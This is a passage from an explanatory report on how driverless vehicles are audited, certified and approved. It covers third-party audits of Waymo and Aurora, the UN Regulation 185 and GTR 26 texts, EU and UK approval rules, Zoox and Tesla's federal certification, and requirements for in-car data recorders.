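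According to IAS, a certifier must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. If the certifier refuses a certificate, it must explain why to the client, but it has no general duty to tell the public. Anyone may ask whether a particular certificate is valid.

A developer that fails a voluntary audit can keep quiet about it. The results that companies announce therefore tend to be favourable, and nobody can tell from them whether an auditor is strict or lenient. Gatik, a driverless trucking company, promised in advance to publish the findings of two assessors, TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research, according to FreightWaves' *Third-party validation*. If the company keeps it, such a promise is more informative than an announcement made after a pass.

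Later checks, known as surveillance, depend on the certification scheme's rules. The certifier must periodically re-examine products that carry a certification mark. ISO/IEC notes that some schemes consist only of testing a sample of the product type, with no later surveillance.

### Process, product and performance

An auditor's verdict can concern a process, a product or its performance in use. The rain example shows how far apart these are.

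| Object of the verdict | What the auditor establishes | Example | How the taxi could still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A procedure exists and staff follow it | Engineers repeat the rain tests before every release and record the results | The procedure tolerates too many failures |
| Product | A particular version meets a specification | The tested version detects a dummy cyclist at 40 metres in artificial rain | Real rain affects the sensors differently |
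| Performance | The record in actual use is good enough | The fleet injures cyclists in rain no more often than an agreed rate | The miles are too few, or an update has changed the car |

Suppose the written procedure allows a release if the car fails to detect the dummy in time in no more than six of 600 runs. Staff could follow the procedure exactly, and an auditor could correctly report full conformity. But if real rain behaved like the artificial kind, a fleet with that 1% failure rate that passed 10,000 cyclists on a wet day would detect about 100 of them later than claimed. The auditor would have made no mistake, because nobody had asked them whether six was a sensible limit.

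A verdict on process still has some value, because a company that tests carefully and records what it finds should catch more faults than one that doesn't. The verdict is also available before the fleet has driven the enormous distances needed for a judgement about deaths. It supports a prediction about performance but cannot replace measurement.

Waymo researchers draw a related distinction in *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), where they score each claim on two kinds of support. Procedural support means that the company has specified a process, and implementation support means that it can show it has applied the process. The researchers assess the state of the evidence separately. They intend the method mainly for internal decisions about what to improve, and call it a starting point for judging a whole case's credibility, "not conclusive on its own". A company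 using the six-miss rule could score well on both kinds of support.

Management system certificates have the same limit. According to BSI, the British standards body, such certification shows that a system meets specified requirements, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives. A system that reliably achieves a weak objective set by the company can therefore pass.

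### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's first responder programme in 2024. The programme teaches police, fire and ambulance crews how to deal with driverless cars, and Waymo had trained more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies. The reviewers compared it with a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. They also took part in closed-course tests, which Waymo says confirmed that its car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene. They concluded that the programme was consistent with industry standards.

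The track tests gave the review some evidence about the product as well as the process. They could show that the car was able to follow an officer's instructions, but not how often cars would fail to on real streets. The stalled Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin doesn't prove the verdict wrong, since Waymo could have trained every crew in the city and still had a car stall. A passenger or paramedic who took the verdict to mean that such incidents wouldn't happen had read too much into it.

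Waymo announced the other two audits in November 2025. To audit the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, then interviewed employees to check that they applied those policies consistently. Waymo reports that the programme followed all the guidance in AVSC's new document on assessing safety cases and satisfied ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the standard for structuring safety cases.

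In this audit, TÜV SÜD assessed how Waymo's staff evaluate the safety case. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the auditors ruled on whether the argument was convincing or the cars were safe enough. The structural standard, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), could not have settled this for them because it leaves readers to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

The auditors also had no agreed threshold to apply. Waymo uses its own twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether a release is ready, but it acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how companies should demonstrate readiness (Waymo, 2025). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own criteria, but to judge whether they are strict enough, it would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, because neither the law nor the industry had defined this.

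The remote assistance audit was closer to daily operations. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can ask a human agent for more information, although the company says the car remains in control throughout. TÜV SÜD examined training and working practices and spent several days on site, where it could compare what the agents did with what the policies required. It found that Waymo followed AVSC's best practice on uses of remote assistance. In August, nine months after Waymo announced the result, AVSC (2026) published separate guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants, so the 2025 verdict does not show whether Waymo meets that guidance.

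The public can read Waymo's blog posts about these audits, which quote Bijoy Bhaskaran, a TÜV SÜD manager, but TÜV SÜD does not appear to have published the reports. Waymo does not disclose how many employees the auditors interviewed, who chose them, what faults the auditors found, who paid for the audits or when anyone will check again. Bhaskaran described the achievement fairly narrowly, as demonstrating "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". Waymo wrote that the audit verified "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is far more than a few months' examination of two programmes could establish.

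A passenger can learn much more about her risk of injury from Waymo's crash record than from these audits. The audits do give some reason to think that the company has a working system for noticing gaps in its safety argument. That matters most after a software update, before the new version has a crash record.

### The industry's own criteria

AVSC supplied criteria for all three audits, and Waymo is one of its members. According to AVSC, SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed the consortium in April 2019, and Waymo joined in January 2023. AVSC then published the remote assistance document in November 2023, the revised first responder document in April 2024 and the safety case document on October 14, 2025 (AVSC, 2025). Blanco (2025) still listed Waymo as a member in SAE's magazine in February 2025.

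It is unclear how much of these texts came from Waymo. Francesca Favarò, its head of safety best practices, said in 2024 that the company had spent years informing the industry's best practices. She and other Waymo researchers published a method for assessing safety cases four months before AVSC published its own. Waymo probably shared its ideas with the consortium, though the earlier paper doesn't show that AVSC borrowed from it. The audit also probably began before the final criteria were public, because it took several months and Waymo announced the result only about a month after AVSC published the safety case document.

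There are good reasons to let developers write such documents. They know where driverless systems fail, and much of that knowledge is not in any textbook. AVSC's *Who We Are* quotes a RAND report's observation that the consortium's small size helps it agree faster than standards bodies often do. The consortium intends its documents to lead eventually to formal standards. Nat Beuse is chief safety officer of Aurora, a member company that runs driverless trucks and helped write the safety case document. In *Guiding the Industry*, Beuse (2025) argues that sharing lessons raises safety across the industry, and that the document makes companies back their most detailed, testable claims with hard evidence. Without it, TÜV SÜD might have had only a standard on structure and its own opinion to judge by.

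The objection is that the companies being audited helped write the requirements. A consortium that works by consensus will find it hard to adopt a requirement that an important member can't meet, and cyclists, passengers and ambulance crews are not members. ISO's procedure is slower but broader, since an international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. Beuse wrote, eight days after publication, that the AVSC document reflected a standard Aurora already met and exceeded. If the same was true of the other contributors, an audit against the document would confirm what they already did and seldom make them change anything.

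Industry criteria seem well suited to finding companies that lag behind their peers. They are much weaker grounds for telling the public that the leading companies are safe enough, because the leaders' current practice defines a pass. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing its result for each requirement and stating what it thinks the criteria omit.

### A broader audit at Aurora

Aurora has undergone both kinds of examination. In 2024 TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety management system, the company's processes for finding and controlling risks, and reported that Aurora had consistently implemented another AVSC best practice. In 2026 Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, to review its safety case.

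Edge Case spent three months reviewing the structure of Aurora's whole safety case and then checking a sample of claims that it chose itself. Its criteria were broader than those in Waymo's safety case audit and included safety elements from the federal regulator NHTSA, the driverless vehicle standard UL 4600, the automotive electronics standard ISO 26262 and the same AVSC document on safety cases. Edge Case concluded that Aurora's case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained, and that facts supported the safety claims.

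This audit got closer to the product than Waymo's did, because the auditor examined claims about the trucks and not only the company's way of handling such claims. But the announcement, like Waymo's, gives no sample size and lists no faults. If Edge Case checked 50 claims out of 1,000 and found them all sound, by the 3/n rule as many as 6% could still be unsound. The announcement also presents the result as evidence of the system's "readiness for America's highways", although it reports no crash rate and no limit on acceptable risk.

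Edge Case discloses that Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board, and says that he does not select projects or influence the content of reports. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier would have to treat such a tie as a possible risk to its impartiality and show how it had removed or minimised any risk it found. Aurora's audit was not a certification under that standard, so readers have to judge Edge Case's impartiality largely from its own disclosure.

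Edge Case has an even closer role at Torc, another driverless trucking company. Torc (2025) announced that the firm would carry out independent assessments and that the collaboration would bring its safety case into line with AVSC's guidance. Torc also requires third-party endorsement before driverless deployment, with feedback during development. Early feedback is useful because engineers can fix a gap more easily before they have built the rest of the argument on it. But an assessor that has helped shape a safety case is partly assessing its own work. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers from helping clients design the products they certify, and anyone applying that rule to safety cases would have to decide where feedback ends and design begins.

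### Certifying software that changes

Like a safety score, a certificate can go out of date when the software changes. If a company updates its software every four weeks, three releases will appear during a three-month audit, and the verdict may describe software that the cars no longer run. The evidence behind the verdict can go out of date too. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that systems are safe, imagines a critic asking how relevant evidence about a previous version can be to the present one. If each update made 2% of the still-current evidence obsolete, about 23% of the evidence in an unrevised safety case would be out of date after a year of 13 updates.

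ISO/IEC 17065 requires the client to promptly report any change that might affect its conformity. The certifier then decides whether to repeat the evaluation, review and certification decision, and records its reasons for skipping any of them. This is manageable for a kettle whose heating element changes once in five years, but a driverless car could need a fresh examination every month. The procedure also relies on the developer to recognise which changes matter, and its engineers may believe the most dangerous update is harmless.

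One response is to divide the safety case into modules and re-examine only those that a change affects. According to Torc, engineers trace which parts of the case depend on the altered component, what evidence they must update and whether the old assumptions still hold. If an update alters only how a car recognises cyclists, its developer repeats the detection tests and keeps the existing evidence about the brakes. The product standard already allows for this by letting a certifier omit some activities on the basis of certifications it has already granted, if it can justify the omission.

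A combination of modules can fail even when each module is sound. The taxi in the rain example detects a cyclist at 40 metres and needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph. Suppose the company starts using it on roads with a 40 mph limit. The sensors and brakes haven't changed, so both modules keep their certificates. But at 40 mph, with the same delay and braking, the taxi needs nearly 50 metres to stop, so it could hit a cyclist it detected at 40 metres. A modular scheme therefore has to certify the assumptions that connect the modules, and someone has to test the whole vehicle.

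Another approach is to assess the case repeatedly while engineers develop the system. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes linking each part of a case to the relevant industry standards and looking for gaps early. Assessors who already know the case can concentrate on what has changed, so each round should take less time than starting afresh. However, they work alongside the developer for years, which makes it harder for them to stay independent.

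A certifier could also examine the company's process for handling updates instead of examining each update. AVSC published a process for managing the risk of changes in April 2023 and a best practice on monitoring fleets after deployment that July, so criteria for such an audit exist. Such a verdict can remain valid through many releases, but a company could follow an approved process and still release a bad update.

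Performance limits would cover part of that gap. A certifier might let the company make minor changes under the approved procedure, re-examine major ones itself, and suspend the certificate if crashes reached a fixed number. Suppose a fleet normally has ten injury crashes in four weeks, and the limit is 20. If nothing changed, the fleet would still reach the limit by chance in about one four-week period out of 300. If a release tripled the crash rate, the fleet would reach the limit about 98% of the time, but if it doubled the rate, only about half the time. Deaths are too rare for such a limit to work within the life of one release, so the certifier would still have to judge the safety case for fatal crashes before the software was used on the road.

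## Government approval of automated vehicles

A company that fails a voluntary audit can still run its cars, because the auditor, unlike a government, has no power to stop it. The European Union and India require type approval before a vehicle can be sold, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and steps in later if one breaks the rules.

Type approval and self-certification differ mainly in when an outsider looks at the evidence. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), type approval depends on the tests, inspections and files that an authority sees before sale, while self-certification depends on the reports that reach the regulator afterwards. The two overlap somewhat. For example, EU authorities must keep checking samples to confirm that a factory's cars still match the approved type.

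One-time approval and self-certification both work well for brakes, because an engineer can measure how quickly they stop the car and every car of that type has the same ones. Driving software has no comparably simple test and may change every few weeks. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that a one-time approval cannot account for such changes. Under self-certification, a maker can certify its car only against existing rules, and no federal rule in the United States yet covers how well a computer drives.

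### Two UN texts and their legal status

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, both on automated driving systems. Their content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, and provides common rules that each country can write into its own law.

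The forum's vote sent the text of Regulation No. 185 to the UN Secretary-General, who administers the 1958 agreement and formally notified its members on July 30. Under that notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

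The six months end on January 30, 2027, so No. 185 was not yet in force anywhere in early December 2026. After that date, it will not bind a member that has objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation from the start. A successful objection looks unlikely, since the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom all supported the text.

The forum's vote established GTR 26, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country makes it law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a domestic process for adopting some or all of the regulation. A party that decides it can't do so must tell the forum why in writing. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though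 American regulators may borrow ideas from it.

China has moved faster. In January its delegate described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds detail. On July 30 China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules.

### What the authority examines

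A delegate from Japan who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The approval authority therefore does much the same work as TÜV SÜD did at Waymo and Edge Case at Aurora, but unlike them, it can refuse permission.

The authority may appoint a testing organisation, called a technical service, to carry out the examination, but the authority itself grants or refuses the approval. The table follows the draft GTR of January 2026 as a type-approval country would apply it. The drafters amended some passages before the June vote, so the adopted texts may differ in detail.

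| Step | Manufacturer | Approval authority or its technical service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Runs it over the vehicle's whole life and arranges regular internal and external audits | Audits it |
| Test methods | Shows that its simulator, track tests and road tests give credible results | Assesses whether the methods suit the claims |
| Safety case | Writes it and obtains an independent review | Assesses the argument and evidence |
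| Confirmatory tests | Makes the vehicle available | Decides whether to run tests of its own, and which |
| Monitoring in use | Tracks performance, investigates incidents and reports them | Examines the reports and follows up |

The audit of the safety management system evaluates processes and has the limits of any such evaluation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, pointed out that the draft did not specify how often audits must occur or what qualifications auditors need. Its comments to the American regulator are the most detailed public criticism of the draft.

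Companies can simulate far more situations than they can stage. Suppose a taxi has to detect a cyclist at 40 metres in heavy rain, and its maker simulates 100,000 such encounters without a late detection. By the 3/n rule, that result supports a rate of late detection below 0.003%, but only if simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does.

The authority can check this by having the maker repeat 50 of the encounters on a wet track. If the car is on average 8 metres closer to the dummy when it detects it than in the simulator, a simulated detection at 45 metres probably means a real one at about 37, which contradicts the claim. The maker would then have to correct the simulator and run the 100,000 encounters again.

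The draft also required documents on the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance objected that assessors should check whether the simulator's results are reliable, not employees' credentials. The objection is reasonable, because an assessor can learn more about a simulator by comparing its results with 50 track runs than by checking its programmers' qualifications. But a comparison covers only the situations that someone chose to compare, so the assessor still needs some reason to trust the simulator's results in other situations.

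The authority has to judge whether the argument in the safety case is good enough to justify putting the car on the road, a question that TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo left open. The manufacturer must also have the case independently reviewed, though the draft did not state whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. If this is allowed, the authority may be the first outsider to judge the argument.

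Assessors will sometimes have little to examine, because some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. An assessor could ask for the distance at which a car detected a cyclist in the rain, but a system of this kind may have no separate detection step to measure. Japan has told the drafting group that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It proposes to work out whether these systems need their own rules, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports.

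Confirmatory tests let the authority check the manufacturer's claims on a track or on the road. The draft GTR let each country decide whether to use them. The tests can't establish how often the car fails. If a car mishandles 5% of the situations on the authority's list, it will still pass 20 randomly chosen tests about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The tests are more useful for catching a manufacturer whose file doesn't match its car, especially if the authority picks situations where the simulator predicted a close call.

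After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its cars and report serious incidents to the authority. It would help to detect danger before a crash happens. The European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that tested whether simple measurements could distinguish a crash from normal driving. The best measurement, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means that someone using it to tell one crash from one stretch of normal driving would be right about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to detect a worsening trend across a fleet, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

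In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Two authorities could fill such a gap differently and reach different verdicts on the same car. A guidance document meant to align authorities' interpretations is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

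### The competent and careful driver

The draft's general safety requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than driving as safely as the average driver.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If impaired and distracted drivers covered a tenth of the miles and had a third of those crashes, the remaining drivers would have about 2.8 per million miles. A robotaxi with a rate of 3.2 would then be safer than the average human driver but less safe than the average driver who is neither impaired nor distracted.

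Nobody has the mileage figures to do this calculation in practice. Engineers can instead describe how a careful driver behaves. They can model an attentive driver, as Waymo does in its internal tests, and check whether the automated system avoids every collision that the model avoids. They can also write down what careful driving consists of, as Koopman does for streets near schools.

UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows all of these. It uses the careful driver as a general concept for comparison, and manufacturers explain how they define and apply it. They may combine approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. National differences in driving are also relevant. This flexibility is sensible while the research is unsettled, but it means that the manufacturer proposes both the standard and the evidence that its car meets it. An authority without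 its own view of the standard will find it hard to reject a well-written definition that happens to suit the car.

Critics with different interests agree that the phrase is too vague. The Alliance objects that the draft gives no baseline or way to demonstrate equivalence, and quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such performance standards "do not yet exist". Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests and rates products, told NHTSA that the comparison is a sound starting point but needs objective criteria, so that companies can certify that they meet it and the agency can verify this (Consumer Reports (2026)).

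For now, the Alliance would rely on another principle in the draft, that the car must be free of unreasonable risk. It argues that this is more workable than the draft's absolute rule that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions, because sensors get blocked and cars cannot stop instantly. The Alliance is right about the absolute rule, but "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful", and using it would drop the one useful part of the "careful" standard, a description of the driver the system must outperform.

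### Approval in the EU and Britain

The EU had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026.

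The examination resembles the UN one, with a safety management system, a check on simulation tools and an assessment by the approval authority or its technical service. The 2022 text differs in defining unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The robotaxi with 3.2 injury crashes per million miles would be acceptable under that definition alone.

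The regulation also gives the software that matters for approval an identification number. This ties the verdict to particular software.

EU member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. A company with EU approval could therefore still need permission from a city or national government to run a taxi service.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected to a provision in a draft of the EU rules under which manufacturers would define acceptance criteria and approval authorities would assess them. ETSC wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they met it. The same objection applies to the UN guidance on careful drivers.

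Once UN Regulation No. 185 is in force, it could become another route into the European market. EU law incorporates UN vehicle regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules, according to a paper from the Council of the EU.

In addition to vehicle approval, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving, but only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which puts this standard in statute as well as in technical rules.

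The Act makes a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the car drives. This is usually the manufacturer or software developer. A separately licensed operator oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board. Before the Act, the UK government planned to issue guidance on what a sufficient safety case from the entity and the operator would contain. A person who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

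The UN texts do less to settle who is to blame. The motoring federation FIA welcomed their adoption but warned that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### Zoox, Tesla and American self-certification

In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The law requires them to be objective, so that a company can test its own car and know whether it complies. The states mostly decide whether a driverless car may operate on public roads.

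A company that adds a driving computer to an ordinary car can certify the car in the usual way, however well or badly the computer drives, because the car still has a steering wheel and pedals. Federal certification becomes difficult only when a company removes those controls. Two companies did so in 2026 and dealt with the problem differently.

Amazon's Zoox designed a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. It asked NHTSA for an exemption from the standards that require human controls. Roy (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that on July 29 Zoox became the first company to receive such an exemption for a commercial robotaxi service. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years but may not sell any to the public. It must also report problems such as crashes and inappropriate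 stops, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave.

NHTSA found the Zoox vehicle as safe as one that meets the standards the agency waived. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded what the agency requires of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The exemption therefore addresses whether the vehicle is safe without the equipment that the waived standards require, and NHTSA is still monitoring how well it drives.

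Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla notified NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards instead of asking for an exemption. On September 3, it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in a small number of Cybercabs. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

The dispute is over which federal standards are "applicable" to Tesla's Cybercab. Tesla holds that federal rules on manual controls do not cover a car without them, according to DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA set out to examine the data and process behind the certification, including how far it depended on deciding that some standards did not apply.

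Tesla's reading has some merit, because a rule about how a brake pedal must work has no purpose in a vehicle that no human can brake. But NHTSA has been proposing to remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive, which would be largely unnecessary if the requirement already didn't apply to them. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings in a year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, and that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. Zoox also evidently thought it needed permission for its similar vehicle.

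Tesla may therefore turn out to have certified its car under rules that do not exist yet. However, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) notes that self-certification is the normal procedure in the United States, not a shortcut Tesla invented. The investigation is not a finding that the car breaks the rules, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result as of early December 2026.

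A passenger cannot tell from the exemption or the investigation whether a Zoox or a Cybercab is more likely to hit a cyclist. If NHTSA finishes rewriting its standards, companies will no longer need exemptions for vehicles without pedals. Vehicles like the Zoox will then lose the only federal examination they now receive before launch, unless something replaces it.

### What might replace it

NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that covers driving. So far, the agency has only listed possible chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment. It asked for comments on the list on July 31, 2026, and will accept them until July 31, 2027, though it may extend the deadline. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and combine them at the end.

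Several of those topics match the UN text, and the comments on that text show what the argument will be about. The Alliance supported adopting the GTR internationally but opposed reviewing safety cases before deployment in the United States. It called this a form of type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to carry out. It added that no country yet has the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for. The draft also set no deadline for a decision and provided no way to appeal. The Alliance wanted NHTSA to audit documents instead and concentrate on cars already in use.

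Consumer Reports, by contrast, wanted NHTSA or an outside expert to assess safety cases. It warned that without independent assessment they would become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car was safe enough. It also insisted that a safety case must not excuse a company from meeting the ordinary standards. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted laxer ones. About 79% supported a "vision test" to show that the car can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver.

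The Alliance's two main arguments are hard to reconcile. It argues that regulators should set measurable standards for performance, because regulating a company's processes guarantees no minimum level of safety. But it also argues that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a computer drives as well as a careful human. Each claim is reasonable on its own, but accepting both means that, at least at the federal level, nobody outside the company judges the car's driving before it carries passengers.

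Its point about capacity is stronger. An authority that cannot follow the argument in a safety case may approve whatever looks thorough, and passengers would then trust a government approval that adds nothing to the manufacturer's own assessment. American aviation authorities approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. Under self-certification, it is at least clear that passengers are relying on the manufacturer's word.

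### Weighing the two designs

Supporters of approval before sale usually argue that it stops dangerous cars before they hurt anyone, while opponents argue that it also delays safe cars, leaving people to be hurt by the human drivers those cars would have replaced. Which effect is larger depends on how many applicants are dangerous and how quickly a regulator would catch them without a review.

Suppose that a review takes six months and that each company's fleet would have driven 10 million miles in that time. Judging by Waymo's own benchmark, delaying a system as good as Waymo's would lead to about 31 more injury crashes. A system with twice the human crash rate would cause about 38 more injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, or about 75 more if, without a review, the regulator needed a year to get it off the road.

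On these figures, a review that caught every bad system would prevent more injury crashes than it caused if more than about 29% of applicants were bad. If the regulator could remove a bad system within three months, the share would have to exceed about 62%. It would have to be higher still if the review were less reliable. Nobody knows the real share, but Autoware's test results suggest that much worse systems exist. Review would prevent more injury crashes than it caused even if only a very small share of applicants were that dangerous.

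The calculation assumes that every company starts with a full-sized fleet. If a company has to start with a tenth of the vehicles, a bad system does a tenth of the damage while the regulator gathers evidence, and a good one loses only part of its benefit. Injury crashes are common enough that a few million miles would be enough to detect a system that has them at twice the human rate. The conditions on Zoox are somewhat like a limited start, because they cap the number of vehicles and the regulator can change the terms. They apply to Zoox only because its vehicle lacks a steering wheel, which is a poor reason to watch some robotaxis more closely than others.

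Staged permission would not help much in judging the risk of deaths, which are too rare to show up in a small fleet. Someone has to read the safety case to judge that risk, and the UN texts are right to require this. An American regulator could do the same before the first release. For later updates to AI in vehicles, the Netherlands has proposed that authorities working under the UN rules examine how a company manages its data, training and changes, so they would not have to approve every new version of a model.

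Type approval also helps passengers because the authority has to take a public position on the car, which critics can later hold against it. Under self-certification, a passenger can't tell whether NHTSA's silence about a car means that it has checked and found nothing wrong or that it has not looked. Under either system, passengers would learn more if the regulator published a summary of the safety argument and the remaining doubts.

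## What a vehicle must record so that others can check it

Once a driverless car is carrying passengers, a regulator learns how it behaves mainly from records that the car makes and the company keeps. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist in heavy rain, an investigator will want to know what the sensors detected and what the car did in response. She will also need a right to read the file and some assurance that nobody has altered it. The file should identify the software version the car was running, because every other car with that version may have the same fault.

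Engineers have to provide for all of this before the car goes on sale. The UN texts of June 2026 are most detailed about what the car records. They largely leave each country to decide who may read those records, although a 2023 crash in San Francisco had already shown how important that decision is.

### Two kinds of recorder

Many cars already have an event data recorder, the subject of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). It keeps a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and whether the airbags deployed. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a project for the UK Department for Transport, points out that these recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A car can knock down a pedestrian or cyclist without reaching that threshold, so a driverless car may have no record of some collisions with the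 people it puts most at risk.

Engineers also designed these recorders for cars with human drivers, so the data can show that the brakes came on, but not whether a computer had detected a cyclist. The UN texts therefore require a second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It keeps a list of time-stamped events, such as the moment the automated system took control, and a detailed series of measurements that the car saves after a trigger such as a collision.

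| | Event data recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reconstructing a crash | Monitoring how safely the system drives, and showing when it was in control |
| Time-stamped events | None about automated driving | System switched on or off, car left its permitted conditions, fallback manoeuvre begun, collision or severe fault detected |
| What triggers detailed recording | Typically a crash that deploys the airbags | Collisions, including those with pedestrians and cyclists, and some other events |
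| Detailed data | Speed, braking and similar measurements | The car's motion, sensor information and images |

The time-stamped events can settle who was driving. Chen and Hynd note that in Great Britain, if the record showed that the automated system was in control, the authorised self-driving entity would be liable instead of the person on board. According to GlobalAutoRegs, however, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that liability was not the main goal of the rules and wanted the data mainly for monitoring safety.

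The draft sent to the World Forum in March 2026 left blank whether the car must record images. A correction in April made them mandatory, from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it, and amendments in May added the change to the texts awaiting a vote (GlobalAutoRegs lists both). The forum adopted Regulation No. 185 in June with its data recording provisions amended, according to GlobalAutoRegs. To save images from before a crash, the car has to record continuously and overwrite the oldest images until a trigger makes it keep them.

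Seven seconds of recording is long enough for most city crashes. A taxi at 25 mph covers about 78 metres in that time, and it should detect a cyclist at 40 metres, when she is 3.6 seconds away. An investigator could compare the images with the list of objects the system detected. If the cyclist is plainly visible at 60 metres but the system did not detect her until 15, the fault lies in detection, because the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If the system detected her at 45 metres but did not brake until 15, the fault lies in how the software used the information.

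Recording for 7 seconds afterwards may not be enough. If a car hit someone, waited ten seconds and then drove off, the recording would end before it drove off, unless the movement triggered another recording.

Near misses do not yet trigger detailed recording. The group drafting the rules left them to a second phase, and according to its notes from March, it still had to clarify what a near miss is and what recording one would contribute to safety. Hard braking is the obvious trigger, but it happens often. In a paper on heavy vehicles, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers argued that a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive for a system that must store its recordings for several months (GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026)). The storage concern is fair, but a regulator could learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. A car could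 keep the time-stamped entry for every hard stop and the images for only a random sample.

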